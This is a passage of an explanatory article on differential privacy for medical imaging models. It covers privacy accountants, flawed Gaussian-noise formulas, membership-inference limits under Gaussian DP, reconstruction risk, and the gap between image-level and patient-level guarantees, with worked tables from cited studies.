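| PRV or PLD accountant | whole distribution of the privacy loss | 4.4 |

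### How much the choice matters now

The gap between the modern methods is usually modest. Tobaben, Shysheya and colleagues (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification*, calculated ε for the same training runs with both an RDP and a PRV accountant, at δ = 10⁻⁵. The table shows some of their results for the CIFAR-10 photographs. The ranges arise because runs with the same original target used slightly different settings.

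| Training images per class | Original target ε | RDP accountant | PRV accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.30–3.32 | 3.05–3.07 |
| 1 | 8 | 15.80–15.82 | 14.80–14.81 |
| 500 | 1 | 1.22–1.24 | 1.13–1.14 |
| 500 | 8 | 9.28–9.51 | 8.63–8.68 |

RDP gives values roughly 7–9% higher. The choice of δ made a much bigger difference in the smallest experiments. Tobaben and colleagues originally set δ to one over the number of training images, which was 0.1 for ten classes with one image each. A run with ε = 8 at δ = 0.1 has an ε of almost 16 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

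Current Opacus documentation lists PRV as the default accountant, and the library's *Privacy Engine* also accepts "rdp" and "gdp". Users of Google's dp_accounting library choose the accountant themselves. According to its *Privacy Accountant* documentation, the PLD accountant is generally tight but can be slow, while the RDP accountant is faster but less tight. DeepMind's JAX Privacy, which builds on dp_accounting, has separate settings for these two accountants, and its accounting module sets neither as the default.

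The library's name is therefore not enough to identify the accountant, and even the same code can use different accountants on different runs. NVIDIA NeMo's *privacy args* module first uses a PRV accountant to find the noise multiplier, then switches to Opacus's RDP accountant if the PRV calculation fails to converge. A team using such software should check the software's settings after the run to see which accountant produced the result.

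### Two formulas that can give too small an epsilon

Every method in the hospital example gives a true upper bound, apart from small numerical errors that careful programming controls, but two popular shortcuts do not always give one.

One is the textbook formula for Gaussian noise. For a single release that one record can change by at most 1, it sets the standard deviation to

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε.

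The formula's proof covers only ε up to 1. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) showed that the formula gives too little noise once ε is large enough. It fails above ε = 8.43 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and above ε = 7.47 at δ = 10⁻³. The formula's noise shrinks in proportion to 1/ε, but for large ε the noise needed shrinks only in proportion to 1/√ε.

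The error is small just past the limit and grows as ε increases. At ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives σ = 0.485, but the minimum is 0.500, so a release with the formula's noise has a true ε of about 10.4. Zhao and colleagues list twelve papers from 2014 to 2018 that used this formula or an older version of it outside its valid range. One used ε = 31.62 and δ = 10⁻⁴, for which the formula gives σ = 0.137 and the minimum is 0.198. At σ = 0.137, the true ε is about 53.

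At small ε, the same formula overestimates the noise needed instead of underestimating it. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives σ = 4.84, about 30% more than the 3.73 needed. The exact Gaussian privacy profile avoids both errors for a single release, and an accountant avoids them for a training run.

The other shortcut relies on the central limit theorem. The sum of many random privacy losses tends towards a normal distribution, so it is tempting to treat the total as normal from the start. Gomez and colleagues recount how earlier researchers used this idea to summarise DP-SGD by a single number, μ, which measures how far apart two normal distributions are. For Poisson sampling, the approximation is

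μ ≈ q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)),

and a standard formula then converts μ into ε for any δ. This takes almost no computing time, but it is exact only in the limit of infinitely many steps. Real runs have a finite number, and nothing in the approximation guarantees that its error will be on the safe side.

Random batches make the error worse. Most steps don't include the patient's scan and reveal very little about her, but the privacy loss can be large in the few that do. These rare large losses give the total a longer tail than a normal distribution has, and ε at a small δ depends on the tail. In the extreme case of a single step with q = 0.01, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the approximation gives ε ≈ 0.04, while the true value is about 0.20. A limit theorem isn't expected to be accurate for one step, but Gopi and colleagues also found that the approximation significantly understated ε for DP-SGD with q = 0.001,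 σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷. In the same test, RDP significantly overstated it.

The approximation is at fault, not Gaussian differential privacy itself, because a team can also derive a valid μ from a numerical accountant. Anyone who selects Opacus's "gdp" option or reads "GDP accountant" in a paper should check whether it refers to the approximation or the numerical calculation.

### Loose is safe, invalid is not

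A loose accountant gives a larger ε than necessary. If an RDP accountant gives an ε of 15.8 and a PRV accountant gives 14.8 for the same training run, both guarantees hold, and the patients have the same protection. But if an accountant is invalid, the training did not achieve the ε it gives, so the hospital has promised patients more protection than they have.

A loose accountant can still reduce a model's accuracy when a team fixes ε before training, because the team has to add more noise or run fewer steps than the target requires. Gopi and colleagues note that lowering the computed ε from 2 to 1 can allow four times as many epochs within the same budget. By the same square-root rule, the 7% reduction from using PRV instead of RDP would allow about 15% more training.

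Loose bounds also make papers harder to compare. If one team reports ε = 8.6 with a PRV accountant and another reports ε = 9.3 with RDP, the two may have trained with the same settings. Readers can check this if both papers give σ, q, the number of steps, δ and the sampling scheme. They can then run both sets of values through one accountant, without access to the models or the patients' data.

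## How well could an attacker do at a given epsilon?

By the odds calculation used earlier, an observer who was 1% sure that a patient's scan was in the training data could become 97% sure after seeing a model with ε = 8. That calculation uses only ε. A modern privacy accountant can compute the whole privacy profile of a training run, which gives much lower limits on what an attacker could achieve.

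### Membership inference as a hypothesis test

An attacker who wants to know whether the woman in Munich was in the training data has to choose between two hypotheses: the hospital trained the model without her scan, or with it. The attacker examines the model and answers "non-member" or "member". A false positive is an answer of "member" when her scan was absent, and a false negative is an answer of "non-member" when it was present. The true positive rate is one minus the false negative rate or, over many patients, the share of members that the attack finds.

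An attacker can easily avoid either false positives or false negatives alone. For example, one who always answers "non-member" makes no false positives but finds no members. One who ignores the model and answers "member" at random 10% of the time finds 10% of the members at a 10% false positive rate. An attacker has learned something from the model only if their true positive rate is higher than their false positive rate.

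*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) builds a definition of privacy on this idea. Its trade-off curve gives the lowest false negative rate f(α) that any attack can reach at each false positive rate α. If the curve is close to 1 − α, the best attack is hardly better than guessing. The limit holds even for an attacker who has the woman's scan and every other record, knows how the hospital trained the model and has unlimited computing power. It applies to each record separately, including the unusual ones that Knolle and colleagues found to be the most exposed.

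### Two curves for one training run

A single (ε, δ) pair implies a trade-off curve. Let S be the set of models for which the attacker would answer "member". Training produces a model in S with probability α without her scan and 1 − β with it, where β is the false negative rate. The definition of differential privacy then requires 1 − β ≤ e^ε · α + δ. For the models outside S, with the two datasets swapped, it requires 1 − α ≤ e^ε · β + δ. Solving both for β gives

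f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε · α, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − α)}.

Gaussian noise has a different curve. Suppose the attacker sees one number from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 if her scan was absent and on μ if it was present. The best strategy is to answer "member" when the number is above a threshold. A false positive rate of α puts the threshold at Φ⁻¹(1 − α), the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability 1 − α. The false negative rate is the chance that a number centred on μ falls below that threshold:

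f_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

A procedure satisfies μ-GDP (Gaussian differential privacy) if detecting whether any one record was included is at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has mean 0 or mean μ. A smaller μ means more privacy. If the procedure releases one number that a single record can change by at most 1, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, then μ is 1/σ.

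Gomez and colleagues compared the two curves for a published DP-SGD run that trained a 40-layer network on the CIFAR-10 photographs for 2,000 steps, with σ = 9.4 and a sampling rate of about 0.33. The published guarantee was ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and μ was about 1.57. At a 10% false positive rate, an attack on this model could find at most 61% of the members, but the (ε, δ) pair alone only guarantees a limit of 99.95%.

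Both limits are valid for the same model. The (epsilon, delta) pair is one point on the privacy profile, and every other point implies another curve. All of these curves hold, so the attacker's true limit at each false positive rate is the strictest of them. A limit based on one pair must also hold for procedures that leak far more than DP-SGD does.

The published ε was a slightly loose upper bound. A procedure with μ = 1.57 has an ε of about 7.4 at this δ, which probably explains why the figure is 99.95% rather than the 99.97% that the formula gives at exactly ε = 8.

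The next table applies both formulas to a single release with Gaussian noise at δ = 10⁻⁵, using values of μ from Gomez and colleagues. Each percentage is the largest share of members that an attack could find.

| ε | μ | 10% false positives, from the pair alone | 10% false positives, from μ | 0.1% false positives, from the pair alone | 0.1% false positives, from μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 27% | 16% | 0.27% | 0.24% |
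| 2 | 0.50 | 74% | 22% | 0.74% | 0.48% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 98% | 36% | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 1.67 | 99.97% | 65% | 99.97% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 2.00 | over 99.99% | 76% | over 99.99% | 14% |

At ε = 1 and a low false positive rate, the (ε, δ) pair alone gives an almost adequate bound on the attacker's success. At ε = 8, it gives almost no useful bound at either false positive rate, although the noise still limits the attacker considerably.

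### How much a summary loses

Gomez and colleagues use a quantity called regret to measure the loss from summarising a trade-off curve. Regret is the smallest amount by which the exact curve must shift both down and to the left so that no part of it lies above the curve implied by the summary. Formally, it is the smallest κ ≥ 0 for which f(α + κ) − κ ≤ f̃(α) at every α, where f is the exact curve and f̃ is the one implied by the summary.

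Regret also describes the errors of an attacker who starts with some prior belief about membership and makes as few mistakes as possible. It is the largest gap, over all priors, between this attacker's true error rate and the minimum that the summary would allow. For the CIFAR-10 run, the gap is widest when the prior is 50%. The best attacker is then wrong about 22% of the time, but the (ε, δ) pair would allow an error rate below 0.1%. The pair's regret is therefore nearly 22%. Kulynych's *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning* gives it as 21%. The regret of reporting μ = 1.57 is 0.1%.

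Comparing releases by μ also avoids the wrong rankings that ε can give. Suppose two hospitals each release a statistic with Gaussian noise, the first at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁹, the second at ε = 6 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The first hospital's release is slightly more private despite its higher ε, with a μ of 1.26 against 1.31 for the second. At a 10% false positive rate, an attacker could find at most 49% of members in the first hospital's data and 51% in the second's. The first hospital's ε is higher only because it chose a δ ten thousand times smaller. At δ = 10⁻⁵, its ε would be about 5.7.

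### What a positive answer is worth

An attack that finds 61% of members can still be wrong about most of the people it flags if few of the people tested are members. Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 people against a model with μ = 1.57, and 1,000 of them (1%) were in the training data. At a 10% false positive rate, the attack flags at most about 613 members along with 9,900 non-members, so at most about 6% of the people it flags are members.

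The noise contributes little to that figure. Even if the attack found all 1,000 members, only 9% of its positive answers would be correct, because false positives would still far outnumber members. The noise matters more at low false positive rates. At a rate of 0.1%, the attack wrongly flags 99 people and finds at most 64 members, so at most about 39% of its positive answers are correct. The limit based on the (ε, δ) pair alone would be 91%. At a rate of 0.01%, up to 62% of positive answers can be correct, but the attack then finds at most 16 of the 1,000 members.

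These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that 1% of the candidates are members. An attacker who already knows that a woman had a pancreatic scan at the Munich hospital is choosing from a much smaller group than the general population. If 10% of the candidates are members, a positive answer can be right up to 41% of the time at a 10% false positive rate, and up to 88% of the time at a 0.1% false positive rate.

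Researchers have often tested attacks on pools in which half the candidate records are members of the training data. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2020) argued for judging attacks by how often their positive answers are right when members are scarce. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) applied such a test to a leading attack. The attacker could train 256 reference models but could not use the target model's training data to set the decision threshold. When at most 10% of candidates were members, the attack's positive answers often went from nearly always right to much less reliable. The records it flagged as vulnerable also changed a lot from one training run to the next. The tests used photographs, traffic signs and purchase records, so the size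 of the effect on medical models is uncertain.

### The case for reporting μ, and its limits

Gomez and colleagues propose that papers on DP-SGD report μ as the main privacy figure. A team would first compute the exact trade-off curve with a numerical accountant, then find the smallest μ whose curve never rises above the exact one. It could then check that the regret is below 1%, which would mean that the μ curve overstates an attacker's greatest possible advantage (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) by at most two percentage points. Gomez and colleagues found that runs with σ of at least 2 and at least 400 steps met this standard, but any other run needs its own check.

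For the CIFAR-10 run, the central-limit shortcut described earlier gives a μ of about 1.56, close to the numerical value of 1.57, but only the numerical value is a guaranteed bound.

Values of μ are also easy to combine, because the total is the square root of the sum of their squares. If a hospital trains two models on the same patients, each with μ = 1.57, the total is about 2.2. An attacker with both models could then find up to 83% of members at a 10% false positive rate.

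Some procedures don't fit a Gaussian curve. In randomised response, a survey respondent gives a true yes-or-no answer with a fixed probability and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 1, the smallest valid μ for this procedure is about 1.23. This μ implies that an attacker could find 3.2% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, but the true limit is 0.27%, so pure ε is the better summary. The procedure that publishes each record with probability δ has no finite μ, because an attacker who sees a published record can identify a member with no risk of a false positive. Converting an (ε, δ) pair into μ therefore requires knowing the mechanism.

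PATE is another difficult case. PATE methods train many models on separate parts of the data, have them vote on a label, add noise to the votes, and publish only the winning label. Kulynych notes that researchers have no general trade-off curve for this kind of noisy vote. For such methods, Gomez and colleagues recommend reporting the tightest guarantee available together with ε at a stated δ.

Most readers also lack intuition for values of μ. At δ = 10⁻⁵, μ values of 0.5, 1 and 2 correspond roughly to ε values of 2, 4 and 10. Gomez and colleagues have met researchers who believe that Gaussian differential privacy is always an approximation, because early work used it that way. A team can avoid both problems by reporting μ beside ε and δ and saying how it computed each.

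### From membership to whole images

The same curve limits more ambitious attacks. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who knows every record but one and tries to single out the remaining person, infer their diagnosis or rebuild their whole record. If the attacker's best guess without the model succeeds with probability b, their best guess with the model succeeds with probability at most 1 − f(b). At μ = 1.57, a 10% chance of success can rise to at most 61%, and a 1 in 10,000 chance to at most 1.6%.

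Their bound is much tighter than earlier ones. For the state-level data of the 2020 US census, with ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, it shows that the release raises an attacker's chance of inferring a personal attribute by at most 52 percentage points, compared with a limit of more than 99 under a standard analysis.

An image is very hard to guess in advance, so reconstruction should be much harder than membership inference. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024) used this difference to argue for very large ε in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*. They trained models on RadImageNet (over 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images), HAM10000 (10,015 photographs of skin lesions) and MSD Liver (131 CT scans). For each dataset, they estimated the risk of reconstruction by three kinds of attacker.

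The worst-case attacker controls the training settings and already has the target image, so they only have to match it to the model. The relaxed attacker does not have the image, but has an algorithm that either reconstructs it perfectly or fails, and must decide whether it worked. The team calculated theoretical upper bounds for both. The realistic attacker has no access to the data, and the team measured this attacker's success by experiment.

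In the experiment, the attacker runs the central server in a project where several hospitals train a model together. The server adds two layers to the front of the network and sets the batch size to one. Without noise, dividing the gradient of the first layer's weights by the gradient of its biases returns the patient's image exactly. An image counted as reconstructed if its structural similarity to the original was above 80%.

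The table shows the results for the two smaller datasets, at δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷. The skin score is a correlation between predictions and true classes, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. The tumour score measures how much the predicted outline overlaps the true one.

| ε | Skin score | Skin risk, worst case / relaxed | Tumour score | Liver risk, worst case / relaxed | Realistic attack, both datasets |
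|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6% | 0.03% / 0.01% | 1.0% | 1.7% / 1.0% | 0% |
| 8 | 37.5% | 1.2% / 0.04% | 3.0% | 18% / 3.7% | 0% |
| 20 | 42.8% | 22% / 0.8% | 5.6% | 74% / 27% | 0% |
| 10⁹ | 52.0% | 100% / 100% | 29.7% | 100% / 100% | 0% |
| no privacy | 51.7% | 100% / 100% | 28.4% | 100% / 100% | 100% |

At ε = 20, the tumour model was useless. At ε = 10⁹, performance did not fall by a statistically significant amount on either dataset, and the realistic attack still recovered nothing. On RadImageNet, a model with ε = 10¹² scored 70.8%, compared with 71.8% without differential privacy, and the attack again failed.

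The worst-case risk at ε = 8 is 15 times higher for the liver scans than for the skin photographs, probably because a blind guess is more likely to pick the right image out of 131 than out of 10,015. If b is the chance that a blind guess is right (one over the number of images), 1 − f(b) for Gaussian noise is about 18% for the liver scans and 1.4% for the skin photographs, close to the published bounds.

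### Does a very large ε protect patients?

The zeros in the last column come from one attack, and a better attack might succeed. *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023), the preprint of the same study, describes the realistic attacker more fully, as one who may know the size of the images but nothing about their contents. Real attackers also know what the images generally show, such as what a liver looks like. In *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models*, Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) gave a similar attacker an image generator that had learned to remove noise from pictures. They found that this kind of knowledge strongly affected how much the attacker could recover, and that existing bounds did not capture the effect well. A reconstruction can also reveal general features of a person while getting the details wrong.

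Theory supports some increase in ε, but not to a billion. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, 2026) measures privacy loss by a parameter ρ, which is about 1 for a typical guarantee of ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Membership inference becomes possible once ρ is well above 1. The paper proves that for many kinds of data, accurate reconstruction is impossible while ρ is far below d, the number of values in a record. It also gives an attack that succeeds when ρ is far above d, but only for linear regression.

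If the data vary in only s dimensions, the threshold falls to s. Scans of the same organ look alike, so their s is probably well below the number of pixels. An ε of 10⁹ corresponds to a ρ of nearly 10⁹, which is over a thousand times the 810,000 values in a colour photograph of 600 by 450 pixels, so no impossibility result of this kind covers the skin model at that ε. Ziller and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks could come closer to the theoretical bounds, and describe a very high ε as an alternative to using no privacy protection.

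A more basic objection is that preventing reconstruction does not prevent membership inference. An attacker needs to extract millions of bits to rebuild a scan but only one to establish membership. *SoK* (2026), a study of synthetic tables of personal data, reports that reconstruction attacks stopped improving at a fairly low ε, while membership attacks on two of the synthesis methods kept improving up to ε = 1,000. At ε = 10⁹, differential privacy sets no meaningful limit on membership inference.

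Ziller and colleagues accept this and recommend smaller values of ε where membership itself needs protection. They consider such cases rare because the attacker must already have the patient's record. But for the immunotherapy model described earlier, membership reveals a cancer diagnosis that the record does not. A hospital that trained such a model at ε = 10⁹ could tell patients that a known reconstruction attack had failed, but could not promise to hide their participation.

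## Does the guarantee cover one image or one patient?

The limits on attackers in the previous section apply to a single record. In DP-SGD, a record is whatever the training code treats as one example, because the code samples and clips each example separately. In the chest X-ray study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, one example is one image. If a patient has four images in the training data, each is sampled separately and can shift the model by up to the clipping limit. The published ε limits how well an attacker could detect one of those images when the other three are in the data either way. An attacker who wants to know whether the patient was in the data at all can use all four images.

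Images of the same patient also tend to resemble each other. The 2025 monograph *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* warns that example-level DP may not protect people well enough when their examples share features. Exact copies in the training data cause the same problem. Ponomareva and colleagues note that they weaken an example's guarantee in proportion to the number of repetitions.

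As early as 2019, *P3SGD*, a study of pathology images, called image-level protection insufficient and defined two datasets as neighbours if they differ by all the images of one patient. But image-level guarantees are still common. Two chest X-ray studies, *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) and *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), state that their guarantees apply to each radiograph, not each patient.

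### From one record to k records

Group privacy converts a record-level guarantee into one for a patient with k records. Imagine removing the records one at a time. Each removal can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, plus δ. After k removals the factors multiply to e^(kε). The deltas add up too, but each later factor also multiplies the deltas before it, so their total is

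δ(1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

This sum has k terms, and the last is the largest. The training therefore satisfies (kε, k e^((k−1)ε) δ)-DP for the k records together.

Patients in the chest X-ray dataset have about four images on average. The table shows the formula's results for a patient with four images, using the ε values that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues published at δ = 0.000006.

| ε for one image | ε for four images | δ for four images |
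|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 1.2 | 0.00006 |
| 0.54 | 2.2 | 0.0001 |
| 1.06 | 4.2 | 0.0006 |
| 2.04 | 8.2 | 0.01 |
| 4.71 | 19 | 33 |
| 7.89 | 32 | 460,000 |

The first row is a usable guarantee, but its δ of 0.00006 is somewhat high. With roughly 36,000 patients in the training set, that δ would allow about two expected exposures in the worst case. The team could rerun the accountant with a smaller δ, which would increase the reported ε.

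The last two rows provide no privacy guarantee. A probability cannot exceed 1, so every procedure satisfies the definition when δ is 1 or more, including one that publishes all the images. For a patient with four images, at the record-level δ used here, the formula's δ reaches 1 when the record-level ε is about 3.5. For patients with more images, this happens at a lower record-level ε. Even at a record-level ε of 0.29, a patient with 20 images has an ε of 5.8 and a δ of 0.03, and the formula gives no guarantee for patients with 31 or more images.

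Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models*. They fine-tuned part of a model that matches chest X-rays to written reports, using 154,611 images from a Boston hospital. For the version whose loss function the privacy accounting covered, the guarantee was ε = 1.99 at δ = 0.000006 per image. For one patient with 124 images in the full dataset, the formula gives an ε of 247 and a δ of about 10¹⁰³, which the team calls vacuous. For a patient with four images, it gives an ε of 8 and a δ of about 0.009. At seven images, δ exceeds 1 and the formula no longer gives a meaningful guarantee.

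### A tighter calculation for DP-SGD

A δ above 1 means that the formula, which uses only one (ε, δ) pair, has failed. It does not mean that the patient has no protection. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*, calculates the guarantee for k records directly:

1. At each step, the number of the patient's images in the batch is random. With Poisson sampling, it follows a binomial distribution with k trials and probability q.
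2. If j of the images are in the batch, they can shift the sum of clipped gradients by at most j times the clipping limit.
3. The result of the step is therefore a mixture of normal distributions, one for each possible j. The accountant works out the privacy loss distribution of this mixture.
4. It combines the distributions of all the steps in the usual way and reads off ε at the chosen δ.

The result is exact for the worst-case data if the attacker sees the model after every step. Ganesh tested the method on runs of 2,000 steps with q = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The ε for a group grew almost in proportion to k, even when it reached about 50, whereas it grew exponentially under the generic formula. With σ = 1, software that used the generic formula returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more. Google's dp_accounting library supports the tighter method, so a team that has already trained a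 record-level model can calculate its patient-level guarantee.

If ε grew in proportion to k, the chest X-ray model at ε = 7.89 would give a patient with four images an ε of about 32. This guarantee is valid but allows an observer's odds to rise by a factor of more than ten trillion. Gaussian differential privacy gives a similar result. When a hospital releases a statistic with Gaussian noise, four images can shift it four times as far as one, so μ is four times as large. A release with ε = 7.89 at δ = 0.000006 has a μ of about 1.6 for one image and 6.5 for four. At a 10% false positive rate, an attack could find at most 63% of single images, but the limit for patients with four images is over 99.99%. At ε = 0.29, these limits are 12% and 17%.

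Record-level training can therefore protect patients reasonably well if ε is small and no patient has many images. At ε = 8, a typical patient in this dataset loses most of that protection.

### Measured risks to patients

Knolle and colleagues examined how well attacks work against both single records and patients. The number of records per patient varies greatly across their seven datasets.

| Dataset | Records | Patients | Records per patient |
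|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 224,313 | 64,539 | 3.5 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 377,110 | 65,379 | 5.8 |
| EMBED (mammograms) | 360,159 | 19,429 | 18.5 |
| FairVision (eye images) | 28,542 | 28,542 | 1 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k (skin photographs) | 16,523 | unknown | unknown |
| PTB-XL (electrocardiograms) | 21,799 | 18,869 | 1.2 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED (emergency visits) | 418,007 | 201,213 | 2.1 |

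For each dataset, the team trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so a model's training data contained either all of a patient's records or none. Early tests sampled individual records instead and underestimated the risk to patients with several similar records. A likely reason is that a model can be confident about an image that wasn't in its training data if another image of the same person was.

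The team scored each record by the probability that a model trained on it was more confident about it than a model trained without it. A patient's score was the highest score among their records, because an attacker who learns that one record was in the training data also learns that the patient was. In all seven datasets, a small group of patients was highly vulnerable.

Near-perfect scores, of 0.95 or higher, became more common as the models grew. No skin photograph scored that high with the smallest network. The share rose to 1 in 10,000 and then 1 in 1,000 with larger networks, and to the 1 in 10 mentioned earlier when the team also used larger images. These are shares of photographs, not patients, because the skin dataset has no patient identifiers. Chest X-rays showed a similar trend, but with lower risk.

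Small groups of patients were often over-represented among the most vulnerable 1% of records. Mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer appeared there almost 13 times as often as in the whole dataset, and images of extremely dense breasts eight to nine times as often. The models were trained only to predict breast density and were never given the tumour findings. Among emergency visits, records of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, appeared 2.3 times as often as expected. Records of Black patients appeared 31% more often than expected, and those of patients with cancer 18% more often. Most of the largest excesses were in groups that made up less than a fifth of a dataset, but the correlation with group size was only weak to moderate, so size probably explains only part of the pattern.

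Knolle and colleagues then trained models with record-level DP on the electrocardiograms and the mammograms. They set δ to 1/D, the ceiling discussed earlier, where D is the number of records. In most settings, no patient's score exceeded the limit that the guarantee implies for a single record, even though many patients had several records. At ε = 1, some patients' scores exceeded it.

The guarantee limits the effect of adding or removing one record, but the experiment added or removed all of a patient's records, so the high scores do not contradict it. For Gaussian noise at ε = 1 and these values of δ, the limit on the score would be about 0.57 or 0.58. Chance may also explain some of the high scores. Each score compares about 100 models with another 100, which gives it a standard error of about 0.04 near 0.5, and taking each patient's highest score favours upward errors. The group privacy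 calculation does not depend on this experiment, so it is the better argument for the team's conclusion that protecting every patient fully requires patient-level DP.

### Training with a patient-level guarantee

The simplest way to get patient-level DP is to keep one image per patient. Ordinary DP-SGD then protects patients, but the team has to discard most of a dataset like the mammograms. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, notes that keeping more than one example per person is often better, because a larger and more varied dataset can make up for the stricter privacy accounting.

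Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, compare two ways to keep several. One is to cap each person at k records before training, run ordinary DP-SGD, and use an accountant for groups of k to find the noise multiplier. This needs almost no change to the training code. The other is to sample and clip by person. For a medical dataset, each step would work like this:

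1. Sample patients instead of images, each with probability q.
2. For each sampled patient, choose some of their images and average the gradients.
3. Clip this average, then add noise and update the model as in ordinary DP-SGD.

A patient with 124 images then has the same maximum influence on a step as a patient with one. The code can choose different images each time, so training can still use all of them. The method also works for patients with few images. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) applies it to emails and uses every email from people who have fewer than the chosen number.

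An ordinary accountant works for this second method, provided that q is the probability of sampling a patient. For both methods, N, the number used to choose δ, becomes the number of patients. In the chest X-ray training set, N would fall from 153,502 to about 36,000, and the ceiling of 1/N on δ would rise from 0.0000065 to about 0.000028. The team could also keep δ at 0.000006, which would allow an expected 0.2 exposures among patients in the worst case.

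Both methods need reliable patient identifiers, which the skin photographs lack. If a hospital has registered one person under two numbers, the training code will treat that person as two patients.

### What patient-level protection costs

Chua and colleagues measured the loss in performance on text. They fine-tuned a small language model on about 240,000 emails from the energy company Enron and protected each sender. Senders had 13 emails on average, but the median was two and the maximum was 5,049. Their measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

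Without differential privacy, the perplexity was about 19. At ε = 8 it was 28.5 with capped records and 28.3 with sampling by sender, and at ε = 1 it was 33.5 and 33.4. The privacy requirement therefore raised perplexity a lot, while the choice between the two methods made little difference. These increases are measured against training without privacy, so they don't show how much perplexity rises when the guarantee covers senders instead of single emails.

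The best cap depended on ε. At ε = 1, a cap of five emails gave better results than two or ten. At ε = 8, a cap of ten was best. A higher cap provides more varied data but requires more noise, and that noise does less harm when ε is larger. With sampling by sender, using more emails per sender does not require more noise.

These results may not carry over to medical images, but the chest X-ray study allows a rough estimate of the extra noise needed to protect whole patients. Suppose the team had sampled patients instead of images, keeping the batch size at 128 and the number of passes through the data at 150. With about 36,000 patients, q would rise from 0.0008 to 0.0036, and the number of steps T would fall from about 180,000 to 42,000. The product q√T would roughly double, so by the rule from Abadi and colleagues, the same ε would need about twice the noise. Averaging several images per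 patient would make each gradient less erratic, which would offset part of the effect of the extra noise.

In the published results, average AUROC was 87.4% at a record-level ε of 7.89 and 85.8% at a record-level ε of 2.04, which corresponds to an ε of about 8 for a patient with four images. Moving from ε = 8 per image to roughly ε = 8 per four-image patient therefore lowered average AUROC by 1.6 percentage points. Patients with more than four images would still have a weaker guarantee, and a model that samples by patient might do better or worse.

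### Records, patients and sites in federated training

In federated training, several hospitals train one model without pooling their data. Each hospital computes model updates from its own patients' data and sends the updates to a server, which combines them. Knolle and colleagues point out that this arrangement alone gives no protection against attacks on the finished model. Hospitals can add DP, but they then have to choose among three possible units of privacy.

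| Unit | Difference between neighbouring datasets | What the code clips |
|---|---|---|
| Record | one image | the gradient of each image |
| Patient | all of one patient's images | the average gradient of each patient |
| Site | all of one hospital's data | the hospital's whole update |

Medical studies often define the guarantee for one image rather than one patient. *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026) defines DP in terms of a single data point when it reviews earlier federated work on microscope slides and CT scans.

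Terms such as "user-level" and "client-level" can be misleading. Ponomareva and colleagues describe DP-FedAvg, an algorithm in which each participant trains for several steps on its own data, and the total change to the model is clipped before noise is added. This protects each person if the participants are people's phones, but each hospital if the participants are hospitals. *Client-Level Differential Privacy via Adaptive Intermediary in Federated Medical Imaging* (2023) studies this client-level guarantee and how it relates to DP-SGD on single samples.

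A site-level guarantee also covers each patient, however many images they have at the hospital. Removing one patient is equivalent to removing the whole hospital and then adding it back without that patient. These are two site-level changes, so the patient-level ε is at most twice the site-level ε.

Protecting a whole hospital's data is difficult because a medical project may have only a handful of hospitals. Suppose ten hospitals all take part in each of 100 rounds of training, and they want a μ of 1, or an ε of about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The noise multiplier has to be 10. The sum of the ten clipped updates has a length of at most 10C, while the noise has a standard deviation of 10C in every model parameter, so the noise would overwhelm what the hospitals have learned. Setting δ near 1/N would also give a value of 0.1, which is far too large, so the hospitals would have to base δ on the number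 of patients.

Site-level protection is worth considering when a hospital wants to hide facts about itself, such as its rate of surgical complications, which the other two units would not conceal. Sampling and clipping by patient within each hospital protects patients with far less noise. The guarantee is weaker for people treated at more than one hospital, because their epsilons add up, as they do when a hospital retrains a model on the same patients. Hospitals that cannot link their records should describe the unit as one patient at one hospital.

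## How can a medical team choose epsilon?

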